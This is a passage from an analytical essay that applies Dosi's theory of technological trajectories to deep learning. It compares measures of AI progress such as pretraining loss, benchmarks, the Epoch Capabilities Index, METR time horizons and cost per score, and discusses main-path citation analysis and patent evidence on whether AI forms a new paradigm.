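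The measure can also identify designs that set a new direction. Unlike with ordinary distances, a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Suppose design B came after A and before C. If the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to less than the distance from A to C, Frenken and Leydesdorff call B a critical transition. The Douglas DC-3 passed this test against 10 of 12 earlier aircraft, and the Boeing 707 against all seven of its rivals and predecessors. Among Douglas's later airliners, the only critical transition came with the DC-8, when the company switched from propellers to turbofans, as one would hope if the measure detects changes of paradigm.

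The results for the whole industry were less tidy. The proportions of the four-engined DC-4 spread more widely than those of any other design, including the more famous DC-3. After the 707 appeared in 1957, manufacturers took about 30 years to converge on similar proportions. Helicopters showed no clear cycles.

As an illustration, the same calculation can be applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3:

| Characteristic | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Increase |
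|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 96 | 2 times |
| Width (numbers used to represent each token) | 1,600 | 12,288 | 7.7 times |
| Context (tokens the model can read at once) | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2 times |

The six ratios give a distance of about 0.22 bits, so GPT-3 is not a perfect scaled copy. OpenAI widened the network much more than it deepened it.

The distance of 0.22 bits shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends on the units. If context is counted in thousands of tokens, the distance falls to 0.016 bits for the same models. The original study has this problem too. For the DC-3, take-off weight in kilograms divided by fuselage length in metres is 647, while most of the other ratios are below 10, so the choice of units helps determine which ratios dominate. The 0.22 bits also can't be compared with the aircraft results, which used more characteristics and included what users care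 about.

A better reason to regard GPT-3 as an enlargement of GPT-2 is that the change in proportions hardly affects the loss. The ratio of width to depth rose from 33 in GPT-2 to 128 in GPT-3. Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio is about 64, but that any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that a model with only 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's shape. By contrast, an aircraft designer who changed the ratio of wingspan to length that much would have to rethink the whole aircraft.

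### Does scaling have the marks of a trajectory?

On Dosi's account, a trajectory keeps a fairly constant direction, its gains build on one another, and it improves the trade-offs between characteristics.

The direction has been stable in that developers have kept increasing training compute, but they have changed how they use it. They first favoured parameters, then divided compute evenly between parameters and training data, and then trained small models for far longer than Chinchilla's rule suggests. Douglas similarly made the DC-4 larger than the DC-3, the DC-6 faster and the DC-7 able to fly farther, all within the same propeller technology. A stable direction therefore doesn't require fixed proportions, and scaling counts as one fairly easily.

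It is less obvious whether the gains accumulate, because developers usually begin pretraining a new model from random parameters. They do carry over knowledge of how to prepare data, keep a long run stable and divide a budget, along with the chips and software they have already built. Chinchilla's designers needed Kaplan's work even though they disagreed with its advice. This matches Dosi's theory well, since his idea of a paradigm includes what engineers know as well as the products they make.

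The hardest of Dosi's criteria for scaling to meet is that a trajectory should improve trade-offs. A developer who follows a fixed scaling law gets a lower loss by paying for more compute, which moves along an existing trade-off without improving it. Frenken and Leydesdorff make the same point about aircraft, and regard scaling that leaves every trade-off unchanged as "not innovative". Cheaper chips and better algorithms improve the trade-off because they deliver the same loss for less money. Chinchilla improved on Gopher at the same training cost and, with a quarter of the parameters, was much cheaper to run. Bigger budgets alone would not make a trajectory in Dosi's sense. Deep learning has followed one because chips and algorithms were improving at the same time, and scaling laws gave developers a reason to pay for ever larger runs.

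## Which measure of performance defines the trajectory

Frenken and Leydesdorff report that between 1936 and 1956 Douglas doubled the speed of its propeller airliners and increased their range and take-off weight fivefold. A chart of speed would therefore show much slower progress than a chart of range. With AI, the choice of measure can determine whether progress appears to be slowing or speeding up. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models barely improved at predicting text, while the best scores on tests of coding, science and mathematics rose faster than before. Someone who tracked only text prediction could reasonably have thought that the trajectory was ending.

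### Technical and service characteristics

Frenken and Leydesdorff took their division between technical and service characteristics from a 1984 proposal by the economists Paolo Saviotti and Stanley Metcalfe. Producers adjust technical characteristics, such as engine power, to improve service characteristics, such as speed. An innovation lets them improve service characteristics more with the same technical adjustment.

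A language model's technical characteristics include its number of parameters, its training data and the number of tokens it may use for reasoning. Users care whether the answers are right, how big a job the model can finish, how long they have to wait and what they pay. Technical characteristics are poor measures of progress on their own. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, so a chart of parameter counts would show this improvement as a large step back.

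Frenken and Leydesdorff admit that the distinction isn't always easy to apply. Pretraining loss is a hard case because developers don't set it directly and users never see it. It is a bit like an aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio, which engineers use to judge a wing but passengers don't consider. Benchmark scores, time horizons and prices are closer to what users value.

### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released the loss of its base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of the techniques in modern AI, though they may seem to serve separate abilities, harness an intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

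Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. A loss of 1.39, for example, means about two bits per token. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models' perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, and to use it in shared safety standards, which might include limits.

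METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed set of text that OpenAI had taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. METR fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it.

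In terms of perplexity, this is a fall of about 2% a year, then about 14% a year. At these rates, the loss fell further in nine months of 2026 than in the previous four years. METR puts the ratio between the two rates at seven but also gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

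The break might mean that research itself has sped up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz takes the data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong forum user gw offers a more modest explanation, that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply all these improvements at once, along with unused computing power.

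If gw is right, the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, would be a better guide to the underlying pace, and so to the future, than the steep line. Data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer some support for this. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared directly.

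In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, asks for data on how much compute each model took to train. With those figures, one could tell whether the gains of 2026 came from larger runs or from better methods.

OpenAI's curve may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI concedes its test set is small. A change in how OpenAI's software cuts text into tokens could also distort the curve. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 250. If the software cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 1.00. If it uses longer tokens and needs only 225, the average is 1.11, although the predictions are just as good. OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, so a chart that ignored the change would understate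 progress after GPT-4. That could explain part of the flat stretch, but not the steep fall in 2026.

Critics also objected that OpenAI measured only code, which developers have increasingly emphasised in training. Because an average over the usual pooled datasets can hide differences between kinds of language, *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests how well models predict text from 546 separate domains. But Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that the choice of text mattered little, since perplexities on web pages, code and miscellaneous text correlated strongly across 19 open-weight reasoning models, after a correction for differences in tokens. This is good evidence against the objection, though OpenAI may have shifted towards code more than the developers of those models did.

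Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Techkoll quotes Kaplan's main evidence, that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased what models could do but barely changed the loss.

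There is also no reliable way to predict a model's abilities from its loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. People can see what the tasks are, which makes a benchmark easier to relate to real use than a loss. The trouble is that a percentage can't go above 100. A simple model of test scores shows how this distorts a trend:

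p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the share of tasks solved, C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply the score rises as capability passes that difficulty. If a = 1, D = 0, and capability starts at −4 and rises by two units a year, the yearly scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Progress seems slow, then fast, then nearly finished, although capability grows at the same rate throughout.

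Scores in ImageNet's classification contest reached the top of such a curve in 2017, and the organizers retired the contest. A new benchmark starts another curve, so the latest score tends to reflect how new the test is. Contamination can also inflate scores. When test questions get into the training data, as some did with GPT-3, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

A benchmark may also measure something that developers haven't been working on. WeirdML V2 tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI found that progress on it followed a single straight line and did not speed up when reasoning models arrived, although progress on three other measures did speed up. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

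### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to try to get around saturation. Epoch AI uses the formula above, but estimates every model's C and every benchmark's a and D together from a large table of scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks. If an older model and a newer one both have scores on a benchmark of medium difficulty, the index can link an easy benchmark that only the older model was tested on to a hard one that only the newer model was tested on.

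According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates that growth sped up by about 90%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, several points above the trend.

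The points have no natural meaning. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Going from 150 to 160 may not take as much improvement as going from 130 to 140, or matter as much to a user. A straight line on this index is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than a straight line on a chart of aircraft speeds.

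Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 held first place for about a year after March 2023, longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus then replaced it with a score of 126.5 against GPT-4's 126.2, though each score's 90% confidence interval spans more than six points. The top score therefore barely rose for about a year, shortly before growth nearly doubled.

The frontier follows whichever company is ahead, and this can mislead too. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), separated the companies and found that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores showed no such break until late 2025, when they also began to grow about twice as fast. Both companies may have sped up for the same reason, at different times, as each learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. A chart of the frontier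 alone could make it look as if the whole field had sped up twice.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can do, using the time that skilled people need for them. METR pays people to attempt a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. It runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of human time rises:

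p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. For example, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. The model fails half the time on tasks that take a person that long, and it may finish them much sooner than a person would.

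In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

Human task time is an easy unit to understand, but equal proportional increases in it don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are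 tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so their progress in those years probably looks faster than it was.

Human completion times are a further source of error, because few people attempted some tasks and nobody finished others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation to account for this uncertainty. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore more reliable for the pace of improvement than for the claim that a model can do 27-hour tasks. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which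 would make the times for those tasks too short and could affect the estimated pace as well.

Some researchers have doubted that the growth is exponential. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data, though it conceded that data alone generally can't rule out either shape. Growth along such a curve slows down, so the doubling time should have lengthened. Instead it has shortened, from about seven months in METR's original 2025 estimate to about half that in the latest. The S-curve may still turn out to be right eventually, but it has described 2026 badly.

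### Cost for a fixed level of performance

The last candidate is the price of a fixed level of performance. For each date, one finds the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score and records its cost per question. Of these measures, this is the closest to Dosi's idea of a trajectory as an improvement in trade-offs, because buying a larger training run doesn't by itself make an old level of performance cheaper.

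*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. The rate varies widely from case to case. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year.

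The measured fall in price depends heavily on the chosen score. A score that only one expensive model has just reached can become much cheaper to achieve within months, while an easy one may already cost almost nothing. Newer, cheaper models may also have trained on questions like those in the test, in which case the same score no longer represents the same ability. Companies may also cut prices by accepting lower margins, without any improvement in the technology.

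This measure's biggest limitation is that it covers only what models can already do. If the best models stopped improving tomorrow, the cost of matching them could keep falling for years. A technology can therefore be near the end of its trajectory in performance while its cost is still falling quickly.

### Was the trajectory ending in 2025?

According to METR's fit, OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.04 over 2024 and 2025 together, equivalent to a 4% fall in perplexity. The highest score on the ECI rose from 126 at the start of 2024 to 155 in December 2025. In early 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index.

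| Measure | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 | What it suggested at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Down about 0.02 a year | Down about 0.16 a year | Close to a standstill |
| A saturated benchmark | Flat near 100% | Flat near 100% | Finished |
| WeirdML V2 | Steady rise | – | Steady progress |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Growth nearly doubled | No clear break, then a high score in November | Acceleration |
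| METR's time horizon | Growth sped up from late 2024 | Doubling about every 3.6 months | Acceleration |
| Cost for a fixed score | Falling many-fold a year | Falling many-fold a year | Fast progress |

Much of the gap comes from what happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but very different capability scores. METR published a related explanation in a tentative note on 5 December. According to Techkoll, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas the ECI and METR's index measure performance when a model can reason at length. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of tokens until the end of 2025, and more from better prediction after that.

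Commercial choices also affected the loss curve. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a loss little better than GPT-4's, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, came out 14 months before GPT-5.5. OpenAI could evidently train a model with a much lower loss in early 2025, but for the next year it released models that predicted text less well. These models were presumably cheaper to run, and users valued what later training had added. On the ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 138, slightly below the 141 of o3-mini, a small reasoning model released the month before.

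In December 2025, someone who relied on loss would have been roughly right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but wrong to conclude that the technology had. The pretraining stall ended within three months. The ECI and the time horizon tracked progress in 2024 and 2025 better than loss did, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This is because people write AI tests with current models in mind, and both measures reward the kinds of checkable task on which developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning.

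### What makes a good performance variable

A good variable has to be comparable over time. Aircraft range is easy to compare, since a kilometre in 1997 was the same as a kilometre in 1913. Loss is comparable if the test text and the method of counting tokens stay the same, but only within one company until developers agree on shared data. Scores on a single benchmark are comparable until models approach the maximum. The ECI and the time horizon remain useful for longer, but their units may vary in size along the scale.

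The variable should also track something that users value. The time horizon and the cost of a fixed score meet this criterion best, because an employer can understand what it means to hand over a day's work or to pay a tenth as much. But the time horizon's 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, and METR's tasks are mostly software. Loss meets the criterion worst, though it is useful to the people who train models.

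The last requirement is that the current method should not define the variable. Vacuum quality was a sensible measure for valve engineers, but it can't be applied to transistors, which have no vacuum. Cost per calculation works for both. Loss has the same weakness as vacuum quality, because measuring it requires a model that assigns probabilities to the next token. If developers switched to systems that learn by acting, as Sutton hopes, those systems might have no comparable loss. A chart of loss would then show the old method levelling off but would not show its successor. In Dosi's theory the criteria of progress are part of the paradigm, so engineers will tend to favour a variable that their own method improves.

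None of the five measures meets all these requirements. The best way to judge whether deep learning's trajectory is ending is probably to use the time horizon for models at the frontier and the cost of reaching a fixed score for models behind it. Loss is then useful for identifying which stage of training the progress came from. Anyone who forecasts an end to the trajectory should name the measure in advance, because at least one of the five will usually look flat.

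## Tracing a trajectory through citations

A performance chart can show that a technology improved, but not whether its engineers were still building on the same knowledge, which matters more for Dosi's theory. Citations offer some evidence of this. Researchers cite papers they have drawn on, and patents cite earlier inventions, so the citations in a field form a rough map of who learned from whom. Main-path analysis looks for the route most of the knowledge seems to have taken through this map.

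### From DNA to fuel cells

The sociologists Hummon and Doreian (1989) introduced the method in *Connectivity in a Citation Network*. They analyzed the links between papers, whereas most earlier studies had counted citations to each paper or grouped similar papers together. They tested the method on 40 milestones in DNA research between 1820 and 1962. Their ten-step main path starts with Friedrich Miescher's discovery of nucleic acid, passes through Oswald Avery's evidence that DNA carries genetic information and Watson and Crick's model of its structure, and ends with Nirenberg and Matthaei's work of 1961–62. A path could start from 31 of the milestones, and all but four of these paths joined the main one.

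Maurice Wilkins, who shared the Nobel Prize with Watson and Crick, was just off the path. He had developed a way of studying DNA with X-rays, and Hummon and Doreian suspected that breakthroughs in method would often end up there. In AI, the same might happen to the ImageNet dataset or the Adam training algorithm.

Bart Verspagen connected the method to Dosi's theory in *Mapping technological trajectories as patent citation networks* (2007), which applied it to patents on fuel cells, devices that generate electricity from a chemical reaction. He thought that earlier quantitative methods had not shown the engineering side of trajectories. Martinelli's *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory?* reports that reading the patents along the paths revealed the rise and decline of different lines of research, including metal-air batteries. Other researchers have since mapped more technologies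 this way. For example, Epicoco's *Knowledge patterns and sources of leadership* (2013) traced the miniaturization of chips through patents from 1976 to 2008.

### Counting the paths

In a citation network, each paper or patent is a point. An arrow runs from the older work to the newer work that cites it, because that is the direction in which the knowledge flows. Suppose a field has seven papers and these arrows:

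A → C, B → C, C → D, C → E, D → F, E → F, E → G

A and B are sources, since they cite nothing else in the network. F and G are ends, since nothing cites them yet.

One of the most popular ways to weight the arrows is the search path count, which Batagelj, in *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis*, dates to a visit to Pittsburgh in 1991. It works as follows:

1. Count the routes that reach each paper from a source. A source counts as 1, and any other paper gets the sum of the counts of the papers it cites.
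2. Count the routes that lead from each paper to an end. An end counts as 1, and any other paper gets the sum of the counts of the papers that cite it.
3. For each arrow, multiply the number of routes reaching its start by the number leaving its tip. The product is the number of complete paths that use the arrow.
4. Find the path from a source to an end whose arrows have the largest total.

| Paper | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
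|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes from a source | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Routes to an end | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The network has six complete paths. The arrow from C to E carries 2 × 2 = 4 of them, and the arrow from C to D carries 2 × 1 = 2. A path through E, such as A → C → E → F, totals 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, while one through D totals 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The main path therefore runs through E. It could start at B or finish at G with the same total, so it isn't unique.

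### Other weights and other searches

Hummon and Doreian used their own weights rather than the search path count. One, the search path link count, includes paths that start at any paper, not only at a source. Another counts pairs of papers by multiplying the number at or before the start of an arrow by the number at or after its tip.

| Arrow | Search path count | Search path link count | Pairs of papers |
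|---|---|---|---|
| A → C, B → C | 3 each | 3 each | 5 each |
| C → D | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C → E | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| D → F, E → F, E → G | 2 each | 4 each | 4 each |

All three weights favour E here, and Hummon and Doreian also got the same DNA path from each weight they tried. But the link count is biased towards recent arrows, and the pair count towards arrows in the middle of the network.

The search procedure can matter more than the weights. Step 4 above is a global search, because it compares whole paths. A local search starts at a source and takes the arrow with the highest count at each paper, without looking ahead. It can also run backwards from the ends. A key-route search starts with the arrow that has the highest count anywhere and extends the path in both directions, so the path always includes that arrow.

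The answers can differ. Suppose the work from D to F had taken two more papers, so that it ran D → H → I → F. There would still be six complete paths, and every arrow on this branch would be part of two of them. But the route through D would now total 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11, more than the 9 for the route through E. A global search would now select the route through D, while a forward local search and a key-route search would still select the one through E. Global searches favor long chains, so a group that publishes its work in many small steps has an advantage over one that publishes the same work in a single paper.

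Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, found that the weights may hardly be worth calculating. They tested several kinds of path on artificial networks, where they knew the most direct route, and on more than twenty real ones. Taking the path with the most arrows worked about as well as the traditional method. Adding up the logarithms of the path counts, which stops a few enormous numbers from dominating, gave similar results.

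Their more serious criticism is that any single path leaves out many papers of similar importance. They recommend reporting every paper on any of the longest paths. In the original seven-paper network, every path has three arrows, so their list would include all seven papers, and D would no longer look like a side branch.

### The main path through AI patents

The most detailed main-path study of AI is Iori, Martinelli and Mina's *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects* (2021). They selected 114,670 American AI patents from 1976 to 2019 using patent classes and keywords, and added the other patents that these cited. The resulting network has 514,599 patents, about 2.7 million citations and 3.2 × 10^19 possible paths. They traced the main trajectory using the search path count with a global search, and confirmed that forward, backward and key-route searches gave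 the same one. They also included older AI patents when they drew the path.

The path is almost entirely about speech recognition. It starts with systems at Bell Laboratories and the Japanese company NEC that matched sounds to stored templates of words. In the mid-1980s it reaches two patents on hidden Markov models, one from Bell Laboratories and one from IBM. These models treat speech as a sequence of hidden states and estimate the probability of each. Decades of refinements follow, with larger vocabularies and more attention to grammar and translation. After 2000 the path narrows to a few large companies, passes through patents connected with Apple's Siri and Amazon's Echo, and ends with Facebook's work on translation and deep learning.

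The two hidden Markov model patents show the method's value. Each received fewer than 200 citations in thirty years, so a simple citation count would not have revealed their importance.

But a history of speech recognition is a strange summary of AI, since deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition. The main path may run through speech recognition partly because patents in that subfield cite each other heavily. If patents in a subfield typically cite two earlier patents from the same subfield, ten generations of citations produce 2^10, or about a thousand, routes back from a single patent. If they typically cite four, there are about a million routes. The main path can therefore run through a subfield that has not contributed more knowledge than others. Iori and colleagues describe speech recognition as the densest part of the network. They also regard its history as a mirror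 of AI's as a whole, which is fair for the move from hand-written rules to statistics but less so for what came after 2012.

*Mapping technological innovation dynamics in artificial intelligence domains* applies a path link count to AI patents worldwide and describes AI's development as "multi-path". That seems more accurate than describing it as a single line.

Iori and colleagues also compared the number of paths through each patent with its funding. Patents with government support had about three times as many paths as other patents, after allowing for timing, subfield and a few other characteristics. The effect was strongest in the technology's early stages and weakened later. The Department of Defense was the most frequent sponsor. These findings support Dosi's view that public agencies help to select a trajectory, although agencies may also have been good at choosing promising topics.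 The results held when Iori and colleagues tried to correct for that possibility.

Studies of research papers are harder to find. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020) followed the topics of machine learning papers and found renewed interest in the design of neural networks around the time deep learning took off. Because it used the papers' wording rather than their citations, it can't show whose work researchers built on. Main-path studies of AI that cover the years since 2020 seem to be rare. The main path through a network of papers would probably include AlexNet and the Transformer, but that is still a guess.

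### What citations miss

Citation networks miss some of the most important knowledge in AI. OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training method from its 2023 report on GPT-4. Researchers still cite the report, often just to identify the model they used, and each citation adds a link to the network even though almost no design knowledge has been passed on. Engineers who move between companies also carry a great deal of knowledge that citations don't record.

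Preprints cause a more technical problem. AI researchers publish much of their work online before a journal or conference accepts it, so a database limited to formal publications has gaps. Authors also revise preprints, so an older paper may end up citing a newer one that already cites it. The algorithm can't handle such loops, because they would make the number of paths infinite. Even the DNA network contained one, between two papers from 1956, and Hummon and Doreian had to delete a citation to remove it.

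People also cite famous papers out of habit. Suppose that G in the seven-paper network cites C for this reason, though it draws only on E. The new arrow carries only two paths, so it doesn't displace the route through E. But the arrows from A and B to C now carry four paths each instead of three. Habitual citation makes a classic paper look more central without necessarily changing the route that leads on from it.

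One remedy is to sort citations by their purpose. Jiang (2023), in *Extracting the evolutionary backbone of scientific domains*, trained language models to do this for three areas of computational linguistics. The resulting networks could include only citations where a paper extended or used earlier work, or exclude background citations. Different choices produced different main paths, which Jiang treats as complementary views of a field.

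Hindsight in the choice of papers is harder to remove. Hummon and Doreian took their milestones from Isaac Asimov's popular history of genetics, so they applied their method only to discoveries he had already judged important. Similarly, someone who collects papers by searching for "deep learning" will find a path that leads to deep learning. In *Mapping Greentech Trajectories in the Universal Network of Patent Citations*, Nomaler and Verspagen avoid choosing a field in advance by mapping all the patents of the European Patent Office together, but it would be hard to do the same for unpublished work.

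Validation is also weak. Researchers usually validate a main path by checking whether it includes the breakthroughs experts would expect. Price and Evans point out that journals tend not to publish negative results, so failures may be missing from the record.

### What a change of paradigm would look like

A main path has no gaps by construction, so an unbroken one does not by itself show that a field has kept to one paradigm. Hummon and Carley (1993), in *Social networks as normal science*, read the long, incremental paths in one journal as a sign of Kuhn's normal science, and their reading is open to this objection. The AI patent path, for example, leads directly from word templates to hidden Markov models, though Iori and colleagues describe this as a change in the underlying technique and logic, the same kind of shift that Moggi treats as AI's fundamental break.

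Martinelli found a better test by recalculating the path as the network grew. The data were 6,214 patents related to telephone exchanges, the oldest from 1924. For most of that time, exchanges used circuit switching, which reserves a connection for the whole call. Packet switching, which came from computer networks, splits information into small packets and sends each separately.

When Martinelli added the patents of the 1980s and early 1990s, the path mostly grew from its existing branches. Adding those up to 1999 changed its structure completely. Several established branches disappeared, and patents previously off the path joined it, including one from 1984. The wording of the patents had changed too. Engineers had been trying to send data through circuit switches, and a 1985 patent application described the preference for the existing type of transmission as "well settled". In the patents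 on the new path, engineers accepted packet switching and worked on its problems, such as lost packets. Companies from the data communications industry also appeared on the later paths.

The path changed direction again when Martinelli added the last few years of data, a period when engineers gave up a hybrid form of packet switching for the kind used on the Internet. This time only the final part of the old path dropped out, and Martinelli counted the change as a new trajectory within the same paradigm. A change in the path is therefore not enough to identify a change of paradigm. One would also want to see engineers working on different problems with different search heuristics and skills.

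Nobody seems to have applied this test to deep learning. It would mean calculating the main path through AI papers up to 2012, then up to 2016, 2020 and 2024. If GPT-3 and its successors extended a path that already included AlexNet, that would support treating AlexNet and GPT-3 as exemplars of one paradigm. If adding the later papers instead shifted the path from image recognition to older research on language, the case for two paradigms would be stronger, provided that the later papers also described different methods and problems. For reasoning models, one might look for a shift to reinforcement learning research that earlier versions of the path did not include.

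The old route should also fall well behind the new one, because two extra papers were enough to change the result in the example above. Drawing every path within 3% of the best, as Iori and colleagues do, would help show whether it has. Citations also take time to accumulate. The 1984 patent was off Martinelli's path for at least a decade, and although AI researchers cite new work much faster than telephone engineers did, the first reasoning models date only from September 2024. A citation test of GPT-3's place in the trajectory is probably feasible now, but one for reasoning models would be premature.

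## A paradigm of its own, or a stage in the history of computing

When Google Translate switched from tables of word counts to neural networks in 2016, its engineers had to learn a different way of building a translator. Someone studying the whole computer industry would only have seen one program replace another. Innovation scholars disagree about AI in much the same way. Some think it may be starting a new paradigm, while others see it as a late stage of the digital revolution that began in the 1970s. The choice between these views determines what would count as the paradigm's end.

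### The evidence from patents

Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*, looked for signs of a new paradigm in patents from around the world. They searched titles and abstracts for AI keywords and found 23,915 companies, universities and other applicants with at least one AI patent between 2000 and 2016. The number of AI patents from these applicants nearly quadrupled from 2000–2005 to 2011–2016, while the number of their other patents grew by 15%.

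Fast growth can still be normal progress, so the team also tested for changes that had accompanied new paradigms in the past. They expected the technology to spread beyond the information and communication technology (ICT) industries, newcomers to challenge the leading inventors, and AI to encourage other inventions.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents from core ICT industries | About 50% (early 2000s) | About 35% (mid-2010s) |
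| Share of AI patents from the 50 most prolific applicants | About 50% (early 2000s) | Under 30% (mid-2010s) |
| Correlation between applicants' AI rankings in consecutive years | About 0.3 (2000) | Under 0.1 (2016) |
| Share of AI applicants patenting in AI for the first time | Just over 55% (mid-2000s) | Almost 70% (mid-2010s) |
| Average age of applicants at their first AI patent | 19 years (2006) | 12 years (2016) |
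| Average non-AI patents in the three years before and after a first AI patent | 24.4 (before) | 43.6 (after) |

Every measure moved toward a new paradigm, and the team concluded that AI may create one. The journal version, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (2025), adds a weaker alternative, "a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm".

Some of these changes are weaker evidence than they look. The number of AI applicants rose from 804 in 2000 to 5,531 in 2016, so the top 50 went from 6% of applicants to less than 1%. Their share of patents was therefore likely to fall. The average applicant filed only about three AI patents a year, so one more could move it a long way up the rankings. The rankings of the top 50 also became less stable, which is better evidence. But newcomers don't necessarily displace the leaders. Fanti, Guarascio and Moggi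 observe in *From Heron of Alexandria to Amazon's Alexa* (2022) that large companies bought many promising AI start-ups, as Google did with DeepMind and Microsoft with Maluuba.

The rise in non-AI patents is large compared with the sample as a whole, where such patents grew by only 5.9% over three years. But Damioli and colleagues acknowledge that they had no proper control group. A company expanding its research will probably file more patents of every kind, including its first in AI. About 80% of the additional patents came from the 10% of applicants that had already been filing the most.

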